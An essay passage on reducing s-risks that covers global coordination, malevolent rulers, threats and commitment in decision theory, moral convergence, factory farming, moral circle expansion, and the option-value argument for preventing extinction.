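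As long as such farmers live alongside people who disagree, their opponents can organise, and enslaved people may be able to escape elsewhere. A united civilisation could prevent both. If most of its members thought that simulated animals didn't matter, they might see growing concern for them as a threat to social order and coordinate to suppress it.

Suppose each of ten independent societies has a 10% chance per century of recognising that some neglected group matters. The chance that at least one does so within a century is about 65%. For a single world society with the same odds, the chance is only 10%, but the change would happen everywhere at once, so the expected share of the world that reforms is 10% in both cases. The advantage of having many societies is that the others might learn from the first to reform.

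But having many societies also raises the chance that a reckless or cruel one will act, as with the ten powers that could each launch a settlement. Unity reduces this danger but makes any moral mistake universal. Which effect matters more depends on whether good ideas spread between societies more easily than harm does. Ideas can cross borders within years, but a single power could do irreversible damage before any reformer persuaded it.

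### Tyranny and malevolent leaders

Baumann points out that past totalitarian regimes were temporary and confined to part of the world, but a stable global dictatorship may become possible. Such a regime would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and its opponents would have no other country to flee to. If machines did the policing, the ruler wouldn't need loyal soldiers.

Much would depend on the ruler's character. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent leaders could harm humanity's long-term future and pose both an s-risk and an existential risk. By malevolence they mean sadism and the psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism that often accompany it.

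Suppose each new world leader has a 1% chance of being malevolent. If other institutions can remove such leaders after a normal term, the world spends about 1% of its time under malevolent rule. If a malevolent leader can make their power permanent, there is about a 63% chance that one will do so within 100 successions, and the suffering may then never end. The only difference between the two cases is whether anyone can remove the leader.

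More stable democracies might reduce the chance that malevolent people take power. DiGiovanni also recommends that companies developing advanced AI protect their systems from hackers and strengthen their internal checks and balances, so that no malevolent person gains sole control. Baumann notes that selecting embryos over many generations or designing artificial minds might give people more influence over the character of future leaders. But a tyrant could use the same technology to breed obedience, so good institutions would need to govern it from the start.

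Tools that help people reason together could also help a tyrant. They work by getting people to state their beliefs and values clearly, and a secret police could use that information. The makers could offer the tools first to charities and democratic governments, but once others can copy the software, this gives those groups only a head start. Letting people contribute anonymously would probably protect them better, although it would make rewarding them for being right harder.

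### Agreements at other people's expense

Cooperation can harm outsiders even without a tyrant. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families. This solves their bargaining problem at the public's expense. He also notes that princes used to settle disputes by buying, selling and partitioning land. The people who lived there seldom had any say.

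Future powers might avoid a war over computing resources by agreeing that each could treat the minds on its own computers however it liked. That agreement would leave those minds without any outside protector. If the powers had remained rivals, one might at least have criticised another's cruelty, even if only to embarrass it.

This problem also concerns researchers in Cooperative AI, who study how to help AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) includes a section on the potential downsides. If the only aim were for AI systems to cooperate more, two trading systems that learned to keep prices high together would count as a success.

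### When the ability to commit is dangerous

A state that can bind itself can make its promises credible, which would solve Fearon's second problem, but it can make its threats credible too. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a rich, stock-trading AI and a researcher who can predict exactly what it will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher wants to avoid losses, so will release the virus only if sure that the AI will pay.

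Once the researcher has released the virus, paying costs the AI less than refusing. An AI that waits until then to decide will therefore pay, and the researcher, who can foresee this, will release the virus. If the AI has already committed to refusing, the researcher will foresee that and not release it. So the ability to commit can protect a potential victim as well as help a blackmailer.

The danger is greatest when both sides commit. If the researcher had already programmed the virus to spread regardless of what the AI did, and the AI firmly refused, each side would lose at least $150 million. Suppose a policy of refusing deters 99 blackmailers in 100, and the last one carries out the threat. Refusing then costs the victim $150 million, while paying all 100 costs $10 billion, so refusing is clearly better when only money is at stake. If the last threat were an s-risk, however, the harm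 might outweigh everything saved on the other 99, though paying would also attract more blackmailers.

Baumann suggests making failed threats less terrible by giving an AI a *surrogate goal*, something it didn't originally care about, in the hope that blackmailers would threaten that instead. For example, an AI might come to dislike people making small blue cubes as much as it dislikes suffering. A blackmailer could then threaten to make cubes, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. But this works only if threatening cubes is at least as effective as threatening suffering, so the AI's dislike of cubes has to be real and visible to the blackmailer.

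*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also describes a game, credited to Slepnev, in which better foresight is a disadvantage. In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In this modified version, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

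An ordinary human plays against an AI that can predict the human perfectly. The human has heard about this ability and expects the AI to foresee any choice and adapt to it, so the human writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, the highest number that still earns it anything. The AI gets $1 and the human gets $9.

The same kind of AI, which uses *updateless decision theory*, refuses to pay the blackmailer but gives way to the human in the number game. This is because the blackmailer acts on a prediction of what the AI will do, so the AI can influence the blackmailer by being firm. In the number game, the AI acts on a prediction of what the human will do, so the human has that advantage.

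In the game, a player who is better at predicting an opponent can end up worse off. A careful civilisation that always found the best response to a reckless rival might keep making concessions, and the rival might become more reckless because it expected them. So becoming wiser doesn't guarantee a civilisation a larger share of the future.

But the game doesn't show that better prediction makes the world worse overall. The players receive the full $10 between them, and if the AI had guessed wrongly and written 5, both would have got nothing. The result also depends on the human being confident that the AI will give way. A sensible human who knew that the AI always writes 5 would write 5 too.

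Suppose the AI always writes 5, and half of its human opponents adapt while the other half still write 9. The AI then earns $2.50 on average, compared with $1 if it always gives way, but in half of the games both players get nothing. If "nothing" stands for a war that causes astronomical suffering, someone trying to prevent s-risks might prefer the unfair 9–1 split. They would have less reason to prefer it if the player who took 9 would use it to cause suffering.

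### Which kinds of coordination leave a way out?

The objections to coordination apply more strongly to some forms than to others, depending in large part on whether people can disagree openly, leave the arrangement or reverse it later.

| Form of coordination | Dissent | Exit | Reversal | Objections it mostly escapes | Objections that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and shared information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lock-in, tyranny | Broken promises; rivals may misuse what they learn |
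| Treaty with a right to withdraw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lock-in, tyranny | Broken promises when power shifts; harm to outsiders |
| Federation with a few fixed powers | Yes | Limited | By vote | Broken promises, most lock-in | Harm to those without votes; tyranny if its checks fail |
| Permanent bargain made before space settlement | Perhaps | No | No | Broken promises, later wars over its terms | Lock-in of mistakes; harm to outsiders |
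| World government without opposition | No | No | No | Wars between states | Lock-in, tyranny, harm to outsiders |

Sharing information looks like the safest place to start. It addresses the first of Fearon's two causes of war without giving anyone permanent power over the rest. But it wouldn't have helped in the ten-year example, where both sides already knew everything and fought because A couldn't bind itself.

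In that example, preventing war conflicts with leaving a way out, because B can safely accept the 60-to-40 split only if A can't abandon it in the second year. A right to withdraw protects people from an agreement that turns out to be bad, but it also weakens every promise in the agreement, so no form of coordination can offer both complete freedom to leave and complete security against betrayal.

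A reasonable compromise is to make only a few rules very hard to reverse and keep everything else open. A ban on threatening to create suffering is a good candidate, because people can follow it while holding almost any other values. Baumann suggests that United Nations conventions could outlaw using AI for threats. He also wants clear rules for space, where he thinks the lack of a coherent framework creates a danger of severe conflict. He adds that laws against causing harm must cover all forms of suffering. A ban that protected only humans would not protect simulated animals, however long it lasted.

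Within a large civilisation, mixing factions might work better than giving each one its own territory. Tomasik suggests that every galaxy could contain groups with different values, each strong enough to keep the others in check. Animal welfarists could then object to cruelty where it happened, without waiting millions of years for a distant congress to act. One group might still eliminate the others locally, but that alone would not give it control of the whole civilisation.

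Every form in the table is at least partly open to the objection that it could harm beings who can't take part. Having people with different values everywhere would also help with this, because although those beings can't vote or withdraw, someone who cares about them might have a vote or something to trade. Dissent is therefore worth protecting even when the majority finds it irritating and the dissenters have been wrong before.

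A group's right to leave would help persecuted people escape a tyrant, but it would also let a cruel group move to another star with a computer full of captive minds. For reducing s-risks, it would be more useful to give each individual being the right to leave whatever group holds it. A simulated animal couldn't use that right without help, so somebody outside the group would need the power to inspect the group's computers and stop the cruelty.

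## Would wiser people care more about suffering?

A right to leave helps a captive mind only if somebody outside cares enough to enforce it. Many people hope that moral reflection would produce such protectors by leading anyone who thought hard enough about ethics to care about every being that can suffer. For that to happen, reflection would have to make people's values *converge*, wherever they started, and lead them towards concern for suffering in particular.

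People's values could converge without people caring more about suffering. For example, everyone might come to agree that beauty matters most, and fill the galaxy with magnificent wilderness and hungry animals. It's also possible that each person would come to care more about suffering than they do now, while people went on disagreeing about nearly everything. That would be much better for reducing s-risks than universal agreement on beauty.

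### Do people who reflect end up agreeing?

A lot of moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other moral disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if somebody pointed them out. Better knowledge and clearer thinking should remove both kinds. People also tend to move towards the views of clever people who have thought about a moral question for longer, which would be odd if values were as arbitrary as tastes in food.

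Some historical evidence supports this too. According to the World Values Survey, societies that industrialise and then turn to knowledge work shift from traditional values towards secular ones, and from a concern with survival towards self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the agreement will last. People with very different outlooks want health and money because these help with almost any aim. A civilisation with plenty of both has to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want minds that feel constant bliss and have few desires, while someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want might consider those minds a waste.

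Social pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The worldwide drift towards liberal values may similarly owe much to which countries industrialised first and who won the Second World War. Modern people also judge past changes in values by the values those changes produced, so it's no surprise that they approve of them.

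The Forethought essay compares reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but that is little evidence of how close they will be after 100 miles. In a toy model (not from the essay), a single number describes each person's moral view, and each round of reflection moves it one unit up or down at random. If two people start with the same view, the typical gap between them after *n* rounds is √(2*n*), which is about 4.5 after 10 rounds and 141 after 10,000.

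If a weak pull also removes 1% of the distance to some particular answer each round, the typical gap is about 4.3 after 10 rounds, but it never grows much beyond 10. A slight pull therefore makes almost no difference at first but an enormous difference in the long run. If humanity has only done its first few rounds of reflection, we can't tell from today's level of agreement whether there is a pull.

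Moral facts, if they exist, could give people a reason to converge on the same values. But the truth about morality might be strange and unwelcome. People might accept it without changing how they act, like those who believe they ought to give more to charity and still don't. If believing it would force them to change, they might avoid hearing the argument for it. Without moral facts, it is hard to see why people would converge, because each would choose how to reflect, including how far to trust intuitions and how far to move from their present values. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, could disagree about which kinds of brain or computer produce the best experiences.

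Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most people with power probably won't both converge on the right view and act on it. They also find it implausible that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI, because shared human nature seems too weak to lead everyone to the same narrow set of values. One defender of convergence agrees in an online essay, giving only a 15% chance that humans converge on something peculiar to humans, 40% that people end up with significantly different values, and 45% that they converge on values some alien minds would share. These are guesses, but they should worry anyone relying on "human values" to settle the matter.

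However, the pessimism applies less to s-risks than to utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to build a nearly ideal future. To prevent s-risks, people need to agree only on what to avoid, and to care enough to make the necessary sacrifices. The two utilitarians who can't agree on the best kind of bliss, for example, would both object to torture.

### Does reflection lead towards concern for suffering?

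The most promising argument that wiser people would care more about suffering starts from experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in the view that goodness is a quality of experiences themselves, and that having a good experience inclines you to believe it is good. The same reasoning seems to work at least as well for agony. Someone with severe burns doesn't need a theory to conclude that the pain is bad, and any creature that can feel such pain could discover the same thing. This would pull moral views towards concern about suffering.

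But it shows only that each being can tell that its own pain is bad. A torturer knows that pain is bad and uses it for that reason. To care about others' pain, people also have to accept that it doesn't matter who feels it, and a mind that felt nothing might not even recognise that pain is bad. Consistency can help people take this step, because anyone who objects to kicking a dog needs some reason for thinking that pigs are different. *Moral circle expansion* (2021) presents evidence that greater concern for some outlying groups makes people more open to concern for others.

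Wealth might also help, because people tire of luxuries sooner than they run out of others to help. Suppose someone gets ln(*c*) units of satisfaction from spending *c* on themselves and *a* × *y* from spending *y* on others. They spend on themselves until another unit would bring them just as much satisfaction if spent on others, which happens when 1/*c* = *a*. If *a* is 0.001, they keep the first 1,000 units and give away the rest. Without becoming any kinder, they would go from giving nothing when they have 1,000 units to giving away 99.9% when they have a million.

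This result depends on the logarithm. Someone who wants to collect galaxies may enjoy the thousandth as much as the first, and would then never reach the point of giving. Today's rich don't give much either. According to the Forethought essay, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of the return. Spending on others helps with s-risks only if those others include the beings at risk.

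There are also reasons to expect people to limit their own reflection. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out but seldom whether it is mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present when you suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, you could no longer justify putting your partner before a stranger. Few people would change the gift because of that suspicion, and many would see the person they might become through such reflection as alien and undesirable.

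People who do reflect may still not put reducing suffering first. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that someone unsure about ethics should give bads such as suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. That is more weight than suffering gets if pleasure and pain count equally. But even at a weight of ten, a future with 100 times as much happiness as suffering would still be well worth creating, however much suffering it contained.

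### What factory farming, slavery and animal protection can show

Factory farming is the most important historical test, because its victims are as powerless as the likely victims of an s-risk. DiGiovanni says about 70 billion land animals were killed in 2020, up from about 10 billion around 1970, but the 2020 figure now looks low. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports that the number grew continuously for 60 years, to 83 billion in 2022. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* gives the latest total, 87.9 billion for 2024.

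That is 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Since 1970 the number of animals killed per person has roughly quadrupled. The trade publication Green Queen reports an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms. These totals leave out fish, which the United Nations counts by weight, not individually.

During the same half-century, science advanced, schooling spread and most of the world became much richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think animal farming may directly cause enough suffering to cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Even if they are wrong about how much it causes, knowledge, wealth and better institutions evidently don't guarantee concern for those who suffer.

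Knowledge can even make things worse. Someone who learns that beef is bad for the climate and switches to chicken causes many more animals to die, because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow.

A defender of reflection can reply that this was not a test of reflection. Most of the growth came from cheaper production and from people who could newly afford meat, and few of these people have spent even an afternoon thinking about the lives of chickens. That is fair, but it also means that 50 years of schools, universities and a free press did not get most people to think about those lives. These institutions are among the things people hope will make civilisation wiser.

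The abolition of slavery is the best evidence that wiser people would care more about suffering, because it shows that societies can give up a cruel institution while it is still profitable. Most British abolitionists had never been enslaved and had little to gain. But enslaved people also rebelled, escaped and pleaded their own case, and some, such as Olaudah Equiano, wrote books that persuaded readers. The Forethought essay points out that many advances against subjugation came from the victims' own protests, strikes and arguments, and chickens can't do any of these things. It also notes that a number of countries gave up slavery under British pressure, so the spread of abolition doesn't show that each country reached the same conclusion by reflecting.

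Animal protection is closer to what preventing s-risks requires, because it shows that people can come to protect beings that cannot demand it. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens took effect in 2012. But such laws mostly govern how farmers treat each animal, and the number of farmed animals continued to rise.

Concern for suffering may grow as people reflect, or it may grow when victims can make trouble for those who ignore them. Both explanations predict the end of slavery, so abolition does little to decide between them. Animals can't make that kind of trouble, which would help explain factory farming, but people have also acted to protect animals, which fits better with reflection. So reflection probably has some effect, but it usually isn't enough to stop cruelty when it is profitable and the victims don't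 protest. Simulated minds could be even less likely to protest, because their makers might design them never to complain.

### How a wonderful future could still go wrong

People might treat such minds badly in a future that looked excellent to almost everyone, which is a central worry in *Better Futures*. MacAskill separates *surviving*, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *flourishing*, which is how good the future will be if humanity survives. His illustrative figures are an 80% chance of survival and, if we survive, a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while making the future after survival as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

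He and Moorhouse think flourishing could be so low because a single flaw can spoil an otherwise good civilisation. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people on a restored Earth, then list mistakes that could still lose most of the value that was possible. Its citizens might have the wrong idea of wellbeing, own digital minds, or let whoever reached distant stars first keep them.

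They suggest thinking of the future's value as the product of many factors. If five factors each reach 80% of their ideal level, the product is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33% of the ideal. If any factor is zero, the product is zero.

Because the factors are between 0 and 1, though, their product can't be negative. It can represent a future missing nearly everything worthwhile, but not one full of misery. The common-sense utopia has very little suffering by definition, so a future can lose most possible value without involving an s-risk. Moorhouse explains in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because he and MacAskill think they are very unlikely or not worth attention.

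The model can represent misery if its factors can be negative. Suppose the treatment of digital minds scores −0.1 and the other four factors, such as the size and stability of civilisation, score 0.8 each. The product is then about −0.04. If the other four factors rise to a perfect 1, the product falls to −0.1. As long as the score for digital minds stays negative, improving the other factors makes the result worse.

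Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise than in full convergence. If even a small minority reaches the right view and wants to act on it, it could trade with everyone else. People who care about digital minds might make deals with people who are indifferent to get those minds treated decently, and superintelligent AI could make these deals easier to enforce. Trade works well when both sides can get most of what they want from the same resources, but badly when each side wants to use all available matter in its own particular way.

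It also requires somebody with the right view to have a say in decisions. Suppose one person in a hundred would come to care strongly about digital minds after reflection. A group of ten rulers picked at random has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while an assembly of 1,000 almost certainly does. This is a reason to prevent power from concentrating, even if the rulers would be no worse than average.

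Threats could undo the gains from trade. If 1% of all resources goes to carrying out threats, and each unit of the resulting suffering outweighs 100 units of happiness, the other 99% can't make up for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think preventing such threats may be worth large sacrifices, though they say they have not studied the subject in depth.

*Better Futures* compares the ideal future to a small island that humanity is trying to reach. One reader in the discussion thread questioned that aim because, by the series' own estimate, humanity will probably miss the island. The reader preferred to improve the ship so that it keeps moving into better waters. People who mainly want to prevent s-risks have even more reason to take this view, since they can succeed without an ideal future as long as humanity avoids the worst outcomes.

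### Could wider concern backfire?

A community's *moral circle* contains the beings whose interests the community takes seriously. Widening the circle seems an obvious way to reduce s-risks, and *Moral circle expansion* recommends prioritising this because a lack of moral consideration could harm an astronomical number of future beings.

But people who care about a kind of being often want more of them to exist. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding (2018) borrows Tomasik's example of nature-lovers who protect wild habitats, which also preserves the starvation and disease that wild animals endure. Concern for digital minds might likewise lead people who might otherwise create none to create as many happy ones as possible, some of which would turn out to be miserable.

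Total suffering is the number of beings multiplied by their average suffering. If wider concern cuts the average by 90% but leads people to create 20 times as many beings, the total doubles.

If civilisation spreads through space, even a standard that sounds strict could permit vast amounts of suffering. Vinding considers people who would accept one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. One day in ten years is about 1/3,650 of the time, so if 10<sup>30</sup> beings each live for 100 years, this standard permits nearly 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> years of the worst suffering. If people demanded 10<sup>15</sup> times as much happiness in return, they would still permit about 27 trillion years of it, roughly 2,000 times the age of the universe.

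One reply is that concern based on mistaken beliefs tends to correct itself. Someone who thinks that wild animals live pleasant lives has already accepted that the animals matter, so better knowledge could change what they do. Correcting their beliefs is probably easier than making an indifferent person care. This reply works well for the habitats example, as long as nobody locks in the mistaken policy first. It is weaker for the calculation about space, because someone could know exactly how much suffering settlement would cause and still think the happiness worth it.

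Vinding expects widening the moral circle to be quite beneficial on average, but thinks that promoting greater concern for suffering is better and safer, and that doing both is better still. People who cared more about suffering might extend that concern only to humans and their pets. They might also include everyone in their moral circle and still allow terrible suffering within it, if their concern for suffering didn't deepen too. The case for combining the two seems strong, because without wider concern, future people would probably still create vast numbers of digital minds if these were useful, and would have no reason to treat them well.

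### Questions that no result can settle

Even if a wise and compassionate civilisation built AI that shared its concern for suffering, the AI would still have to decide what to believe about matters it could never check, and what to do when very unlikely outcomes were extremely bad. DiGiovanni calls an idea a *wisdom concept* if people's views on it help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake and nothing clearly shows whether those views are correct. Wisdom concepts include what makes a belief or a decision rational, and what makes one philosophical argument better than another.

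For example, ignoring all probabilities below one in a billion might never produce a visible failure, and whether people saw it as a disaster or a reasonable choice would depend on whether they accepted the rule.

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a deliberately silly dialogue between two copies of AlignedBot, an AI that shares its makers' values and has become as capable as possible at everything that can be tested by results. The copies discuss *acausal trade*, which means cooperating with distant minds they can never contact, in the hope that minds that reason alike will make matching choices.

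One copy proposes doing whatever is best according to the most reasonable beliefs and the most reasonable decision theory. Asked what "reasonable" means, it suggests having copies of themselves think about it, but they are already the copies to whom the humans left the question. The other copy then estimates a probability of 0.213 that certain distant minds, which love making pointy shapes, reason as it does. It trusts its methods because they have produced good Brier scores in the past. The first copy asks why success on those questions is a reason to trust the methods on this one. Any answer depends on another untested principle.

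Finally they decide to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and work out an idealised version of it, but they get stuck again when one of them asks what "idealised" means.

Both copies are far more intelligent than their makers, but whenever they try to justify a principle, they have to appeal to another principle, to more copies or back to the developers. At some point they must accept a starting assumption, and they have only the ones their makers gave them, on purpose or by accident. Those assumptions will also shape any successors they build. Handing such questions to more capable minds may therefore pass on our own starting assumptions and give them much more power.

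Even a promise to stay open-minded can lock in an assumption. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wise" using its current theory of probability. The AI later rejects that theory, but its commitment still binds it to the theory.

The dialogue is a caricature, as DiGiovanni says. More capable minds could still find contradictions in our assumptions, or arguments that humans would accept at once but have never thought of. These discoveries might rule out many bad starting points, though several consistent ones would probably remain. It is also hard to tell from outside which starting point an AI has. If an AI does excellent work and has never tried to seize power, its record so far would look the same whether or not it shares its makers' standards on questions that can't be checked against results.

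## Can we leave the problem to wiser successors?

Later generations might inherit some of our mistaken assumptions, but they would have better evidence and far more time to think, so it seems sensible to leave the hardest decisions to them. Someone unsure whether space settlement would be good, or how much happiness makes up for a unit of suffering, could work on keeping humanity alive until wiser people can answer both questions.

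The argument for leaving the problem to wiser successors is based on *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open so that somebody can make it later with better knowledge. A family unsure whether to sell its house can wait a year and still sell, but if it sells now, it may never get the house back. Extinction is like the sale, except that nobody would be left to reconsider the decision.

### The argument step by step

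Bostrom made the argument in 2013. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, sets out its steps roughly like this:

1. We are deeply unsure what we should ultimately aim for.
2. If we are, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer the future towards it.
3. So preserving that ability has great option value.
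4. Preventing extinction preserves it.
5. So preventing extinction has great option value.

MacAskill, whom Rozendal quotes, adds that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later or, more realistically, greatly reduce its population. This makes the argument attractive even to people who expect the future to be bad, because their descendants can still take either option and humanity won't have given up a wonderful future if the pessimists are wrong. DiGiovanni describes how somebody who would otherwise work on s-risks might work on survival instead, even though it looks second-best today, in the hope that later reflection will reveal a better priority while people are still around to act on it.

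According to Rozendal, an asset has high option value when people are unsure whether they will need it, when losing it is irreversible or very costly, and when they can use new information to choose later. Human civilisation meets the first two conditions. Another intelligent species might evolve after us, since Earth will probably stay habitable for complex life for at least a few hundred million years, but nobody could make that happen if extinction turned out to be a mistake. Rozendal has doubts about the third condition, because survivors might learn that the future looks terrible and still be unable or unwilling to change it.

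In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine one option future people would have, which is not to settle space or to stop settling it. They point out that a complete estimate of how good the future will be would already include people's chances of noticing and correcting mistakes, so option value isn't an extra kind of value. Adding it to such an estimate counts the same benefit twice.

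### What a long reflection would require

People need time to use the option, and the *long reflection* that MacAskill and others propose would provide it. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe, and then think before taking irreversible steps such as settling other stars.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give several reasons why later people might reflect better than we can. They would probably be more intelligent, have more philosophy to draw on, and know more about other beings' experiences. For example, a machine that let people feel what a caged hen feels might quickly settle some arguments about cages.

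Everybody has to wait, and the longer the reflection lasts, the more likely it is that some group will launch settlers before it ends. If the chance of a launch is 2% per century, it is about 18% over ten centuries and 87% over a hundred. Lowering that chance would take close monitoring of every group able to build a starship, and whoever did the monitoring would also have great power over the reflection. If they could forbid departures for 10,000 years, they could probably also forbid arguments that threatened their position.

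It is also unclear when the reflection would end. Rozendal notes that every known theory of how to compare populations of different sizes has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable, and doesn't expect ethicists to agree any time soon. A thousand years might help, but philosophers could also spend that time finding more problems with every theory. People who badly wanted to leave could then reasonably complain that nobody could tell them what they were waiting for.

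More time also doesn't help if people never ask the right question. A commenter on the forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* imagines paperclip-making AIs that hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. The commenter expects that many humans, too, would reflect carefully and then accept enormous s-risks for the sake of enormous happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. On this view, option value is most reassuring when you will make the later choice yourself, though even then you might become selfish in the meantime. Humanity as a whole may want things you find horrifying.

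### Why the worst futures are the hardest to correct

Even if a long reflection would work, it may not happen in the futures where it is needed. Gloor, quoted in the forum post, argues that people who make this argument imagine a future controlled by modest, philosophically sophisticated altruists. He says such people, if in charge, will already have avoided most bad outcomes, so leaving the decision to them means acting on a downside-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". He expects most future suffering to come from cases where things unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control.

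According to the forum post, the same thought applies to the inhabitants of a dystopia. To end their civilisation, they would need to reflect carefully and coordinate, and if they could do that, it is unclear why their world would be so dystopian.

Rozendal distinguishes between the ability to change course and the motivation to do so, both of which a future society needs. Suppose a civilisation runs a trillion suffering programs because they are useful. If one indifferent government controls it, that government could stop but doesn't want to. If ten rival powers control it, they might all want to stop, but none dares to go first. A united and compassionate government could stop and would want to, but it would probably have checked whether the programs could suffer before running them.

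"Probably" is important here, because good people also make mistakes. A compassionate government might discover only after 200 years that its software suffers, and then replace it. That future would be terrible for 200 years and good afterwards, and extinction would have prevented the good part. So the strength of Gloor's objection depends on how much future suffering would come from ignorance and how much from indifference, rivalry or malice. The option would be quite valuable if most of it came from ignorance, but factory farming suggests that most of it would not, since the industry kept growing long after anyone could find out what it was like.

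The objection also looks stronger when the only options are carrying on and shutting civilisation down. Few societies would vote for their own extinction, but many might pay a little more for software that feels no pain, or stop sending out new settlers. People need less virtue to make a correction that requires little sacrifice. This helps when people are mildly indifferent to the suffering, but hardly at all when rulers want it or use it as a threat.

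Gloor gives option value some weight. Some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, so wise successors would still have something to prevent. They might also discover facts that change which risks matter most, such as vast suffering elsewhere that only a surviving civilisation could relieve. And if reflection leads people to place great value on creating happiness, they will presumably create a lot of it, so the future would be better by those standards than it looks now. But Gloor rejects the claim that a credence of only 1% to 20% in such optimistic values is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. He thinks option value becomes highly relevant only once that credence is reasonably large.

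### How much is the option worth?

Some invented figures show how much depends on the successors. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bad future worth −20, and an 80% chance of a good one worth 3. If nobody can change course, the expected value of surviving is

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6,

so extinction, at zero, would be slightly better. Now suppose that the rulers of the bad future would avert the harm with probability *q*. The option is then worth

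0.2 × 20 × *q* = 4*q*.

If our successors would avert it half the time, the option is worth 2 and surviving has a positive overall value of 0.4. If they would avert it only 2% of the time, the option is worth 0.08 and the overall value is still negative, at −1.52. Surviving breaks even if they would avert it 40% of the time. Two people who disagree only about their successors' character can therefore disagree about whether survival is good.

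These figures treat all bad futures as equally bad, which hides Gloor's main point. Suppose instead that the 20% consists of a 15% chance of a mildly bad future worth −4 and a 5% chance of an appalling one worth −68. The expected harm is still 4. If people would correct the mild case 60% of the time and the appalling one never, they would correct 45% of bad futures. But the option would be worth only 0.15 × 4 × 0.6 = 0.36, rather than the 1.8 we would get by multiplying 45% by the expected harm, because the corrections happen only in the mild case.

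People might also use the option by mistake. In the original example, if there is a 4% chance that they wrongly end the good future, the expected loss is 0.8 × 3 × 0.04, or about 0.1, slightly more than the 0.08 they gain by ending the bad one 2% of the time. A commenter on the forum post calls this "option disvalue", a term that also covers the option of losing control and ending up in the worst possible future. Rozendal similarly warns that a small group might bring about extinction just when the future looks wonderful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think their narrower option is very unlikely to have negative value, because that would require people to give up space settlement for moral reasons mainly in cases where, on reflection, we would have wanted them to go.

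Their own example has two uncertainties. After ideal reflection, we might hold a downside-focused view or a balanced one that also values creating good things. And the future might belong to indifferent rulers or to good ones, who share whatever values we would have reached. These are their invented values for space settlement:

| Our view after reflection | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers |
| --- | --- | --- |
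| Downside-focused | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good rulers who reached a downside-focused view would stay at home, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option is therefore worth 2.5, but it removes only 10 of the 115 units of harm in the table. The −100 remains because indifferent rulers have no reason to stay at home.

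Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled a wider range of possibilities. When the 90% confidence interval for the future's value ran from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07. If the future's value follows a bell curve centred on zero with that same range, perfectly wise successors, who would cancel every bad future and no good one, would make the option worth about 0.22. The modelled figure of 0.07 is about a third of that, which seems generous given how Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe the requirements.

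Future people would make a better decision than we could only if they had better values, better judgement about what settlement would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that to forgo settlement, future people would have to pass a threshold in *all* three, and that this threshold may be quite high. People who know that settlement would be disastrous may still go ahead if they can make a fortune from it, and a government that resists the temptation still has to stop everyone else from settling. Slightly wiser successors might therefore provide no option value.

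Leaving the problem to successors can make sense even if they don't share your values exactly. Suppose you care only about reducing pain, and they care equally about that and two other things. They might still reduce more pain than you would by deciding now, because they would know much more about the universe.

The option's value also depends on why you are uncertain. It is valuable if you are optimistic about future people but can't decide whether a downside-focused view is right, because they may well work it out. If you are sure of your values but fear that future people won't be altruistic, you gain nothing by leaving the decision to them. Most people who worry about s-risks seem to have at least some of that fear.

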